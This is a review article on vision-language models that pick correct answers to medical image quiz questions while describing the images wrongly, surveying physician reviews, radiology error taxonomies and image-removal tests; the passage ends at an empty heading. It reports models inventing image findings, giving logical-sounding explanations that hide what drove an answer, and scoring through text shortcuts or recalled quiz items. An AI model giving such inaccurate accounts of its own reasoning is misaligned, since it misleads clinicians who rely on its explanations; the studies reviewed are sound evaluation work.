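# Correct answers with flawed visual reasoning in medical image question answering

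## Image-based diagnostic questions and two ways to grade them

Medical image question answering means answering written questions about a medical image, such as a CT scan, a photograph of a rash or a microscope slide. Most medical AI systems do one job, such as finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, so a single model can attempt questions from dermatology, radiology and pathology. Researchers have mostly tested these models by counting correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but a model can choose the right diagnosis and still describe the image wrongly. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that physicians found a flaw in the explanation behind 35.5% of one model's correct answers.

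That model was GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, which OpenAI released in September 2023. It was the first widely used model on which researchers studied the problem. By October, Wu and colleagues had published case studies, *Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?* (2023), in which GPT-4V could recognize the type of scan and the body part but could hardly make accurate diagnoses. Far stronger models have since replaced it, so error rates measured on GPT-4V describe only a model of 2023 and early 2024.

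### The NEJM Image Challenge

Much of the evidence comes from the Image Challenge, an online quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that tests the diagnostic skill of health professionals. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, collected all 948 items that appeared between 2005 and the end of 2023. Each item has a medical image, a question and five options, one of them correct. Some items include little more text than "What is the diagnosis?", while others add a short case history with symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results. The journal supplies an official answer and a short explanation.

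Random guessing would score 20%. People who took the quiz on the journal's website averaged 49% over the 945 items that Buckley and colleagues analyzed. The items are hard partly because the journal picks interesting and unusual cases, which also makes them a poor sample of routine clinical cases.

An early preprint of the physician review by Jin and colleagues reproduces one question in full. A 52-year-old woman with end-stage kidney disease was on peritoneal dialysis, in which waste from the blood passes through the peritoneum, the membrane lining the abdominal cavity, into fluid that is then drained. The drained fluid had been bloody for a month. She had also had three episodes of bacterial peritonitis, an infection of that membrane, in the past twelve years. Physical examination and laboratory tests were unremarkable, and her doctors took a CT scan of the abdomen. The quiz-taker must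 choose the most likely diagnosis from calciphylaxis, encapsulating peritoneal sclerosis, fungal peritonitis, peritoneal carcinomatosis and tuberculous peritonitis.

The answer is encapsulating peritoneal sclerosis, a rare condition in which a fibrous membrane forms around the small intestine and repeatedly obstructs it. The other four options are distractors, the usual name for the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. According to the official explanation, the scan showed extensive calcification (deposits of calcium) along the peritoneum, and surgeons who looked inside found the membrane thickened and covered in chalklike deposits. (The preprint's appendix misprints the correct answer as carcinomatosis, directly above an explanation that describes sclerosis.)

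GPT-4V chose the right option. It described the scan as showing a thickened peritoneum encasing loops of bowel, with "no overt calcifications". The reviewing physician objected that there were significant calcifications and that they were vital to the diagnosis.

The model may have reached the correct answer from the thickening it described, which is a real sign of the disease, or from the case history. AMBOSS's *Encapsulating peritoneal sclerosis*, an entry in a medical reference work, lists long-term peritoneal dialysis as the most common cause, and the history includes both the dialysis and twelve years of infections. A well-read student might pick the right option without opening the scan. We can't tell from this one response which cue the model used.

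### How a model produces an answer and an explanation

The standard design has three parts, which *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) calls a visual encoder, a modality connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). The connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image vectors followed by the question in one sequence.

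From there the model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives the formula for text alone, and the version with an image adds one more condition. At step *i* the model computes

p(tᵢ | image, question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the image, the question and everything it has written so far. It picks a token, appends it and repeats. GPT-4V is not open-source, so outsiders can only assume that it works along these lines.

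This procedure produced both the statement about calcifications and the choice of option B. No separate step compares a finished sentence with the scan. The image vectors influence every token, but so do the text of the question and the habits of phrasing the model learned in training. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual training objective, predicting the next token, contains no incentive to preserve the image content that the visual tokens carry at the start. A fluent description of a scan is therefore weak evidence that the model got the details from the scan.

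A model's rationale is the explanation it writes with its answer. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4V to write one in three sections: a description of the image, which they call image comprehension; the medical knowledge relevant to the question; and step-by-step reasoning that ends in a choice. Because the choice comes last, the description and the recalled facts are already part of the model's input when it chooses, and they may well affect its choice.

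These explanations are still generated text, though, not a record of the computation. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, cites experiments in which reordering the options changed a model's answer, but the model still gave logical-sounding reasons that hid the real cause. Researchers dispute how often this happens. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of these explanations are merely incomplete, since no short text could list every factor that influenced an answer.

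A physician can grade a rationale without settling that dispute, because a statement such as "There are no overt calcifications" is a claim about the scan and is true or false regardless of what produced it.

### Grading the answer and grading the rationale

Outcome-only grading scores only the final answer. A response gets 1 if the chosen option matches the official answer and 0 if it does not, and the average over all questions is the final-answer accuracy. A short script can grade any number of questions this way. Process review also checks the image description, the stated knowledge and the reasoning steps. In the review by Jin and colleagues, physicians had the official answer and explanation and marked each of these three sections correct, partially correct or incorrect.

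The distinction is older than GPT-4V and comes from work on mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two as ways to train a model on grade-school problems. They measured wrong answers and also trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which the written solution contains at least one wrong step. They counted trace error separately because an answer key is enough to filter out solutions that end in a wrong number, but bad steps that end in the right number are much harder to filter out. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues describe such solutions as false positives and as the main weakness of checking final answers.

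In medical quizzes, a hidden flaw is an error in the rationale of a response whose final answer is correct. Such flaws can probably occur more often here than in arithmetic problems. A guess at an integer answer is rarely right, whereas a random guess among five diagnoses is right one time in five, and a guess informed by the case history is right more often.

An answer can be right or wrong and a rationale sound or flawed, which gives four combinations:

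| Final answer | Rationale | Outcome-only grading | Process review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Correct | Right for good reasons |
| Right | Flawed | Correct | Hidden flaw |
| Wrong | Sound | Incorrect | Wrong despite good reasons |
| Wrong | Flawed | Incorrect | Wrong, with an error in the rationale |

The preprint has examples for most of these. GPT-4V was shown an image of a man with an itchy, streaky rash across his back. It described whip-like marks and correctly identified shiitake mushrooms as the cause, and the physician accepted all three sections. On the sclerosis item, it gave the right answer with a flawed rationale. On a blood smear from a woman with severe burns, it described large or clumped platelets and chose an option about platelet clumping. The true cause was fragments of red blood cells that a machine had miscounted as platelets. The description, reasoning and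 answer were all wrong, so grading the answer alone would have detected the error.

A wrong answer with a sound rationale is harder to find. The nearest case is a man with a mass behind the abdominal cavity, where the right answer was Erdheim–Chester disease and GPT-4V chose sarcoidosis. The physician marked the description and the reasoning correct and the recalled knowledge partially correct. This grading is generous, because the reasoning relied on structures typical of sarcoidosis that the official explanation does not mention. Clear cases should be rare, because a model whose observations, facts and inferences are all right can only choose a wrong option if the question leaves the diagnosis open or the model makes a mistake at the last step.

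Final-answer accuracy combines the top two rows of the table. If *a* is the number of right answers with sound rationales, *b* is the number of right answers with flawed ones, and *N* is the number of questions, then accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/*N* and the hidden-flaw rate is *b*/(*a* + *b*). A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of 80% whether all 80 rationales are sound or none are, so its hidden-flaw rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Buckley and colleagues, who graded only final answers on the Image Challenge, list as a limitation that multiple-choice questions might not reveal flawed reasoning behind correct answers.

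The size of *b* also depends on what a reviewer counts as flawed. In the sclerosis item, the physician marked the image description and the reasoning "partially correct", so if only sections marked "incorrect" counted as flawed, the response would have been classed as sound.

### Why process review needs specialists

The quality of process review is limited by how well the reviewer understands the subject. Uesato and colleagues make this point about arithmetic, and they used a single set of problems partly because it was expensive to recruit people who could judge the solutions. Still, most adults can follow a grade-school word problem line by line, but to check the claim about calcifications, a rater has to find the peritoneum on a gray cross-section of the abdomen, know that calcium appears bright white on CT, and tell the deposits from other bright things such as bone or contrast dye.

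A lay rater could sometimes work from the official explanation instead. In the sclerosis item, the explanation reports extensive calcification and the model reported none, which a lay rater would notice. The method fails on another item, about a 12-year-old boy with a slipped capital femoral epiphysis, in which the ball of the hip joint and the thigh bone below it slide apart. In the official explanation, the thigh bone moves forward and outward. GPT-4V wrote that the ball had moved backward and toward the midline. Both statements describe the same slip, and the physician marked GPT-4V's description correct, but they look contradictory to a lay reader.

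Explanations are also short and leave out most of what an image shows. In a question about a skin disease linked to internal cancer, GPT-4V described multiple liver lesions on the CT scan. The official explanation mentions a thickened stomach wall and a mass in the right ovary, but not the liver. The reviewing physician accepted GPT-4V's description. A lay rater could have checked it only by reading the scan.

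Photographs of skin look easier to interpret but raise the same difficulty. In its announcement of the review, NIH (2024) describes a picture of an arm with two lesions. The lesions appeared at different angles, so they seemed to differ in color and shape, and GPT-4V failed to recognize that one disease could explain both. According to the NIH, a physician would easily see this. A layperson would have little reason to doubt the model's explanation.

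Jin and colleagues did not test lay raters, so the size of the gap between them and physicians is unknown, but the data suggest that expertise matters. Without outside resources, a senior medical student answered 61.4% of the questions correctly and the physicians 77.8%. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more hidden flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917 (1 would mean identical rankings). This correlation is based on only nine people, who each reviewed different questions, so differences between the questions could explain some of it.

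These reviews are small because they require specialists. Buckley and colleagues needed only an answer key, and they tested four models on 945 items. Jin and colleagues tested one model on 207 questions, with one physician per question in the main analysis, and gave cost and time as the reason.

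## Other clinician reviews and why their findings differ

A second group of clinicians judged GPT-4V's explanations more favorably than Jin and colleagues' reviewers did. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) concluded that when the model chose the right option, its explanation was nearly as good as an expert's. Jin and colleagues found a flaw in more than a third of such explanations. Both results can be true of the same model because the two groups asked their reviewers different questions.

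### GPT-4V on licensing-exam questions

The paper appeared in February 2025, but Yang and colleagues ran their tests in October 2023. They used 227 multiple-choice questions with images: 51 from sample papers of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), 26 from a practice version of a radiology exam, and 150 from AMBOSS's question bank for medical students. GPT-4V answered 84% to 89% of the USMLE image questions correctly, depending on the stage of the exam, and 73% of the radiology questions. It answered 95 of the 150 AMBOSS questions correctly, or 63%. That set was harder by design because it had equal numbers of questions from five difficulty levels, though the top level holds only the hardest 5% of the bank.

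The review of explanations covers only the AMBOSS questions, because each has an explanation written by physicians. The three raters were a doctor with 35 years in internal medicine, a ward nurse with two years' experience and a third-year medical student. For each question, they compared GPT-4V's explanation with the expert one and chose the better one or called a tie. They didn't know which explanation was which or whether GPT-4V had answered correctly.

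| GPT-4V's answer | Preferred the expert | Tie | Preferred GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (95) | 19 | 61 | 15 |
| Wrong (55) | 47 | 8 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues report one verdict per question and don't explain how they combined the three raters' votes.

The blinding was probably weaker than it sounds, because the expert explanation always supports the official answer. When GPT-4V had chosen another option, the raters mostly had to decide which answer was right. When it had chosen the official answer, both explanations supported the same answer, so a tie was the natural verdict.

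The raters also classified the errors in the 55 wrong answers. They found a misunderstanding of the image in 42, faulty reasoning in 25 and made-up information in 10, with some responses in more than one category. Calling the bones of a foot the bones of a hand, for example, would count as misunderstanding the image. Adding AMBOSS's hints, which typically describe the image in words, raised accuracy from 60–66% to 84–88%. This is consistent with a model that had the medical knowledge but misread the images, although hints written to lead students to the answer may also help in other ways.

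### Why the two results are compatible

The raters listed errors only in the wrong answers, so we don't know how many of the 95 right answers also contained false statements. This study therefore has no rate of hidden flaws to compare with other reviews.

For the 95 right answers, the raters judged that 92 explanations used the relevant case information, 75 covered all the evidence for the answer, and 80 contained an interpretation of the image sufficient to support the model's choice. The last criterion doesn't test accuracy, since a description of a tumor that isn't there can still support a diagnosis of cancer. Of the 55 wrong answers, 51 met this criterion and 42 misread the image, so at least 38 (51 + 42 − 55) did both. In 80 of the 95 right answers, then, GPT-4V wrote something relevant about the image, which may or may not have been true.

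A preference vote can also miss flawed reasoning. If the rate found by Jin and colleagues applied here, about 34 of the 95 explanations would contain a flaw, and the votes could still have come out as they did. A rater can reasonably call a tie between two explanations that reach the same diagnosis through similar facts, even if one puts a lesion on the wrong side. Some of the 19 votes for the expert may reflect errors of that kind, but the votes don't include reasons.

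The questions came from 28 specialties and subfields, but none of the three raters was a radiologist, dermatologist or pathologist, so they may have missed errors that a specialist would have caught.

Some of GPT-4V's explanations were clearly sound. In one question that more than 70% of students got wrong on their first try, the model had to tell a blocked lung artery from bacterial pneumonia. It described a Hampton hump, a wedge-shaped shadow on the X-ray that suggests dead lung tissue, and answered correctly. When Yang and colleagues removed the X-ray, the model changed its answer to pneumonia.

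A third review of the same model was much less favorable. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a survey article, describes a study in which Huppertz and colleagues gave GPT-4V 206 clinical images, with and without information about the patient. The model's first diagnosis was right 8.3% of the time from the image alone and 29.1% with the added information. Across 412 responses, it reported findings that were not in the image 258 times. The model had no answer options to choose from, and the reviewers compared its descriptions with the images.

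### Radiology's Last Exam and its error taxonomy

Later reviews used newer models and often harder images. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 difficult cases for *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, each with a single X-ray, CT or MRI image and one unambiguous diagnosis that a radiologist could reach from the image alone. The cases came without a history or answer options, which could have revealed the diagnosis. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. The best of five models, GPT-5, scored 30%. These scores date from August 2025 and the cases were picked for difficulty, so they are weak evidence about performance on routine scans or about the models of late 2026.

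The prompt told each model to output only a diagnosis, on a single line, so there was no written rationale to grade. For the error analysis, reviewers instead read reasoning traces, the working text that some models produce before the answer. Radiologists and cognitive psychologists then adapted existing lists of human radiologists' errors to what they saw. Their taxonomy has six main types, and they illustrate each with a response from GPT-5:

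| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | Fails to report a visible abnormality | Missed a ureter ballooning into the bladder |
| Over-detection | Reports an abnormality that is not there | In the same case, reported multiple cysts in two normal kidneys |
| Mislocalization | Right abnormality, wrong or imprecise place | Saw a cyst in the chest but did not place it in the heart's right atrium |
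| Misinterpretation | Sees a finding but links it to the wrong condition | Saw a raised collarbone but diagnosed a shoulder dislocation, not a separation of collarbone and shoulder blade |
| Premature closure | Settles on a diagnosis without weighing others | Diagnosed damage to the pons, part of the brainstem, in a case of Joubert syndrome |
| Findings-summary discordance | Conclusion contradicts the findings described | Described overinflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal |

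Four "cognitive bias" patterns, such as favoring diagnoses that are common in public datasets, can accompany any of these. Datta and colleagues present the patterns as tendencies they observed, not as established mechanisms.

Datta and colleagues built the taxonomy to explain wrong diagnoses, but it is also useful for naming flaws hidden behind correct answers. GPT-4V answered the sclerosis question correctly even though its claim of "no overt calcifications" was an under-detection error. Findings-summary discordance is close to the opposite case, in which the description is accurate but the answer is wrong. Datta and colleagues describe under-detection as prevalent but give no counts for any error type, and readers can't tell from the paper whether any of these errors also occurred with correct diagnoses.

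### Radiology reviews that separate findings from diagnosis

A research group in Tokyo has tested several generations of models on Japan's board examination for diagnostic radiology and changed its scoring over that time. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) asked two radiologists to rate four models' responses to 92 questions from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), with a single score covering everything, including image interpretation and explanation. OpenAI's o3 answered 72% of the full set of 233 questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70%, but Gemini's responses tended to get higher ratings. The reason can't be determined from the scores, because a low one could reflect a misread scan, a bad argument or a wrong answer.

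The group's next study, *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), tested three models released in November 2025 alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 94 questions from the 2025 exam, two radiologists gave each response separate ratings for how well it identified and described the findings in the images and for the response as a whole. They then classified the errors in every response whose average findings rating was 2.5 or lower. Of the 109 such responses, 47 described a lesion that did not exist, 37 described a real one badly, 22 missed the key abnormality and 3 ignored the images.

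On one question from this exam, two of the newer models answered correctly despite flaws in their reasoning. A woman in her thirties, 13 weeks pregnant, had a cyst in her left ovary with a nodule on its wall that looked like cancer. All four models correctly chose an endometriotic cyst, a benign condition. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, which was what made the case difficult, and GPT-5.1 also put the cyst on the wrong side. Gemini 3 Pro described the nodule's smooth edge and its appearance on a scan sensitive to dense tissue, took the pregnancy into account and explained why cancer was unlikely. Two of the five newly certified radiologists in the study got the question wrong, so GPT-5.1 would rank above them on this question if judged by accuracy alone.

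Miki and colleagues don't say how many correct answers had poor findings ratings, but we can calculate a range from their totals. GPT-5.1 got 19 questions wrong and had 34 responses with poor findings ratings. Even if all 19 wrong answers were among those 34, the other 15 were correct. In general, if *L* responses had poor ratings and *W* answers were wrong, at least *L* − *W* and at most *L* correct answers had poor ratings.

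| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Poor findings ratings | Share of correct answers with poor findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 11 | 13 | 2% to 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 19 | 27 | 11% to 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 19 | 34 | 20% to 45% |

This assumes that the radiologists rated the same responses that produced the accuracy figures. The true shares are probably in the lower part of each range, since a badly misread scan makes a wrong answer more likely. The shares also exclude errors of knowledge and reasoning, so they don't cover all hidden flaws. A response with one false detail could still average 3 or more, while some of GPT-5.1's low ratings were for saying too little about the images. Still, at least one in five correct answers from a November 2025 model came with a poor account of the images.

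Miki and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. If a model's description of a scan is a guess based on the question text and happens to be right, the radiologist will rate it highly.

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026), a German review, gives the clearest evidence of how much the wording of the review question matters. The researchers gave 180 clinical images to seven models between December 2024 and March 2025. Each model read each image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and complaint. Two radiologists judged whether the findings in each response were plausible for the diagnosis it gave, even if those findings were not in the image. They separately recorded hallucinations, meaning findings absent from the image or a misidentified scan type or body part.

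The radiologists called ChatGPT-4o's findings plausible in 169 of 180 cases (94%). They also recorded a hallucination in 110 of 180 responses when the model was given patient information and in 152 of 180 when it was not. Whether the plausibility figure is for responses with or without patient information, at least 99 responses were both plausible and partly invented. A reviewer who checked only whether the findings fitted the diagnosis would have passed those responses.

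A hidden-flaw rate can't be calculated from this study either. Across all models and both readings, only 17% of the diagnoses were correct. For every model, wrong diagnoses outnumbered responses with hallucinations, so *L* − *W* is negative and the lower limit is zero. Every hallucination could have accompanied a wrong diagnosis, though that seems unlikely.

Studies also differ in what they count. In *Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o Compared to Radiology Residents*, radiologists checked every finding the model listed from emergency abdominal CT scans, so two false findings out of four gave a rate of 50%. The German team would have counted the same four findings as one response containing a hallucination. A model that lists many findings, most of them real, will score much better on the first measure than on the second.

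### Ophthalmology, dermatology and pathology

The closest thing to a review of image findings in 2026 models comes from ophthalmology. *Evaluating multimodal large language models for differential diagnosis of high myopia* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and three other models on records from 100 severely short-sighted patients. Half the patients also had glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Severe short-sightedness changes the back of the eye in ways that can look like glaucoma. The models received retinal photographs, cross-sectional scans and, in nearly all cases, visual-field tests, and had to decide whether each patient had glaucoma. Each model answered once with its reasoning setting on and once with it off.

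Two ophthalmologists, who did not know the true diagnosis, scored all 800 responses from 1 to 5 on clinical logic, on medical knowledge and conclusion, and on use of the evidence. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 was right in 73% of cases, and the two raters' average scores for its use of the evidence were 3.58 and 3.92. Yin and colleagues calculated these averages across both right and wrong answers. The three scores were close to each other for most models, so the raters may not have fully separated how well a response used the images from how convincing it seemed overall. The scan reports also included printed measurements and color-coded warnings from the machines, so a model could use the evidence correctly by reading the printed numbers.

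Most other recent studies in these fields grade the diagnosis. *Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from ChatGPT-5.5 and other models with an answer key. In dermatology, *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) scored the lists of possible diagnoses that configurations of ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in 5,248 responses about 656 photographs. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* (Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel, 2026), experts did read the responses, but they assessed clinical usefulness, safety and quality of information.

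In pathology, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis*, asked o3 and GPT-4o for a diagnosis and the microscopic features that supported it. Their main result is diagnostic accuracy, which was 31.6% for o3 and 18.7% for GPT-4o. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on breast tissue slides. It reports accuracy, the models' stated confidence and the type of reasoning they gave. These measures are useful for assessing consistency but don't establish whether the features the models described were on the slide.

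### What each review could find

The table compares the reviews in which clinicians examined explanations or reasoning traces.

| Review | Models | Questions | Reviewers | What they marked | Errors behind correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V | 207 NEJM quiz items | Nine physicians | Image description, knowledge, reasoning | Counted | Flaw in 35.5% of correct answers |
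| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4V | 150 AMBOSS questions | Doctor, nurse, student | Preference, content, errors in wrong answers | Not counted | Near parity with experts when right; image misread in 42 of 55 wrong answers |
| Datta and colleagues | GPT-5 for the examples | 50 single-image cases | Radiologists and psychologists | Error types in reasoning traces | Not counted | Taxonomy without frequencies |
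| Hirano and colleagues | Four, GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 exam questions | Two radiologists | One overall score | Part of the overall score | Median ratings from 2 to 5 |
| Miki and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and three from November 2025 | 94 exam questions | Two radiologists | Findings, overall quality, error types | Rated but not reported separately | Poor findings in 13 to 35 of 94 responses per model |
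| von der Stück and colleagues | Seven, used up to March 2025 | 180 images, read twice | Two radiologists | Plausibility and presence of findings | Recorded but not reported separately | Hallucination in 74% of responses |
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and three others | 100 patients | Two ophthalmologists | Logic, knowledge, use of evidence | Rated but not reported separately | Average evidence scores from 2.5 to 4.1 |

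A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no clinician review that gives a hidden-flaw rate for a model released in 2026. One may exist, but the studies above suggest that the figure is missing mainly because few people calculate it. Yin and colleagues have an evidence score and a right or wrong answer for every response and could report the two together, as could Miki and colleagues for the models of late 2025. Other work shows only that the problem persisted after GPT-4V. Microsoft's manual audit, in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), describes correct answers with invented image features.

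*Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) has the closest recent design, though it relies largely on one model to grade another's responses. A model first splits each explanation into single steps. GPT-5 then labels each step as true or false, marks whether it is critical to the diagnosis, and classifies any error as one of image reading, medical knowledge or reasoning. Human evaluators use the same error labels. Marking the critical steps would let a reader separate a harmless slip from a false finding on which the diagnosis depends, which a count of flawed explanations can't do. Knowledge and reasoning errors became more prominent when the answer was wrong, so misread images probably make up a larger share of the errors when the answer is right.

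Questions can also be written so that misreading the image lowers the score. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, includes two cases where the patient's history points to the main diagnosis but a second diagnosis depends on the scan. A response that gets the main diagnosis right but makes an error on the second scores 3 or 4 out of 5. The models consistently scored below 5. With only two such cases, this is more a demonstration than a measurement, but the grader can score the diagnoses without judging the explanation.

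## How a model can answer correctly without reading the image

GPT-4V may have answered the sclerosis question correctly by using a shortcut, which is a cue other than the relevant image content that leads to the right answer. In image quizzes, the case history may give away the diagnosis, one option may be far more common than the others in that kind of patient, or the wrong options may be easy to rule out. The published question may also have been in the model's training data. To measure how much these cues contribute to accuracy, researchers use an image-removal test, in which they ask the same question without its image and check how accurate the model still is.

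### Cues in the history, the options and the training data

Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of a Vision-Language Model on Challenging Medical Cases*, ran this test on GPT-4V within weeks of its release. They gave it 934 Image Challenge items with image and text together, with text alone, and with the image alone. It scored 61% with both, lower with text alone, and lowest with the image alone. The text-only score was higher than the image-only score even though GPT-4V often refused to answer when the whole text was "What is the diagnosis?" and refusals counted as wrong.

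How much the image helped GPT-4V depended on the length of the question. Buckley and colleagues sorted the items into ten groups by question length, which ranged from 4 to 128 words. On the shortest questions, GPT-4V did as well with the image alone as with both image and text, and worse than the people who took the quiz. On the longest, it did as well with the text alone as with both, and much better than people. On questions of intermediate length, it did better with both than with either alone. People scored about the same regardless of question length, which suggests that they relied mostly on the image.

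When the text was very informative, adding images lowered performance. The same paper covers 69 clinicopathological conferences, long NEJM case reports in which an expert works toward a diagnosis that pathology then establishes. GPT-4V included the final diagnosis in its list of candidates in 55 cases from the text alone, but in only 40 with the images added. Its first choice was right about equally often (22 cases with text alone and 21 with images), so the images mostly made the rest of the list worse.

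One quiz item shows how a model can use disease frequency to answer correctly. A recent immigrant from Pakistan had skin lesions that neither itched nor felt numb, and only 25% of people chose the right answer, leprosy. Given only the image, GPT-4V chose scrofula, a tuberculous infection of the lymph nodes. Given only the text, it chose leprosy, explaining that the disease is more prevalent in parts of Pakistan and that not every lesion goes numb early on. It chose leprosy again when given both, so the text probably determined its answer. Doctors reason the same way, so this shortcut is not always bad medicine, but a correct answer reached this way doesn't show whether the model can recognize leprosy in a photograph.

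Another question asked for the diagnosis of a patient's rash under ultraviolet light. Without the picture, GPT-4V worked through the five options by elimination and chose erythrasma, a bacterial infection that glows coral red under such light. With the picture, it wrote that the image showed a rash fluorescing coral red. That sentence is poor evidence that it saw the color, because it had supplied the same color from memory without the picture. But GPT-4V also chose erythrasma from the image alone. Either the text or the image was enough for it to reach the answer, and we can't tell which it relied on when it had both.

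Memorized questions are harder to study, because outsiders don't know what GPT-4V's training data contained. Buckley and colleagues compared the 41 questions from 2023, published after the training data ended, with the 893 older ones. If memorization had raised GPT-4V's score much, the model should have done worse on the new questions. It scored 76% on them and 60% on the old ones. The difference may be chance, since with only 41 new questions the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 60% to 88%. The quiz's format also changed over the years in ways that could have made later questions easier. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a large effect of memorization.

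Much newer models also score well on questions that have had less public exposure. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* covers 24 restricted-access exams from 2019 to 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.31% of the questions correctly on the first examination (M1) and 98.37% on the second (M2). Both students and models did worse on questions with images, and the models' scores dropped more. Broad medical knowledge, which a model can have without memorizing particular test questions, probably accounts for much of what a recent model can do from text.

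### Removing the image from newer models

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) ran a longer series of tests on models from 2024 and 2025. They first removed the images from 743 NEJM items and 1,141 similar items from *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. They then repeated the test on 175 NEJM items that clinicians had agreed were impossible to answer without the image. These items had no clues in the text, and many consisted of little more than the question "What is the diagnosis?"

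The figures below come from the preprint. In June 2026, Topol (2026) announced what appears to be the *Nature Medicine* version. He mentions Claude 3.5, which was not tested in the preprint, so the published figures may differ.

| Model | NEJM with image | NEJM without | JAMA with image | JAMA without | 175 items with image | 175 items without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 86.59% | 82.91% | 66.28% | 37.71% |
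| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% | 65.01% | 84.84% | 74.93% | 67.42% | 37.14% |
| o3 | 80.89% | 67.03% | 84.75% | 82.65% | 61.71% | 37.71% |
| o4-mini | 75.91% | 66.49% | 80.46% | 78.44% | 58.86% | 33.71% |
| GPT-4o | 66.90% | 37.28% | 69.94% | 68.89% | 46.29% | 3.43% |

The images are barely needed to answer the JAMA questions. GPT-5 scored less than 4 points lower without them, and the clinicians who rated the question sets also judged most of the JAMA items answerable from the text. A high score on these questions is evidence of medical knowledge but very little evidence of the ability to interpret images.

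On the NEJM items, GPT-5 lost 13 points without the images, or 99 right answers out of 743. If the 175 selected items were among those 743, they accounted for 50 of the 99 lost answers despite being less than a quarter of the set, so the clinicians seem to have chosen well. Even so, GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 right without the image, while random guessing among five options would get about 35. GPT-4o got only 6, the lowest score in the table, because it usually declined to answer, which would be the better response in a clinic.

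To test whether the extra right answers came from the options, Gu and colleagues next shuffled the order of the options on the 175 items, which should make no difference to a reader who knows the answer. Without images, GPT-5 fell from 66 right answers to 56, o3 from 66 to 55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 65 to 58, while o4-mini stayed at 59. They take this as a sign that models had learned which positions tend to hold the right answer, but I think the evidence for that is weak.

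With the images present, the same shuffle raised GPT-5's total by 8, which the preprint attributes largely to random variation. The fall of 10 could also be random variation. 56 right answers remained after the shuffle, so position can explain only a small part of the excess.

The next test was more revealing. Gu and colleagues replaced one to four of the distractors with options taken from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy changed as follows:

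| Distractors replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without image | 37.71% | 33.14% | 29.24% | 24.27% | 20.00% |
| With image | 66.28% | 69.71% | 73.71% | 86.29% | 90.86% |

The task got easier with the image, since a diagnosis borrowed from an unrelated question is easy to rule out by looking. Accuracy fell to exactly chance when the image was removed. The question text therefore contained no clues, as the clinicians had judged, and whatever helped GPT-5 before must have been in the original answer options.

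At least two explanations fit, and the test can't distinguish between them. GPT-5 may have seen the published question and recalled the answer when given the same five options together. Or it may have relied on a pattern in how people write such questions. They choose wrong options that resemble the right answer, so the option that has the most in common with the others is a good guess even for someone who has never seen the quiz.

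In a variant of the test, "Unknown" replaced one distractor, so a model that recognized it had no evidence could have chosen it. Instead, GPT-5's accuracy without the image rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, and Gu and colleagues infer that the models were working by elimination. The size of the rise fits that explanation. Suppose GPT-5 had been equally likely to choose each of the four original distractors. If it then ruled out "Unknown" and spread the replaced distractor's share of guesses proportionally over the remaining options, it would have scored about 45%. However, o3's accuracy fell by 3 points.

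### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

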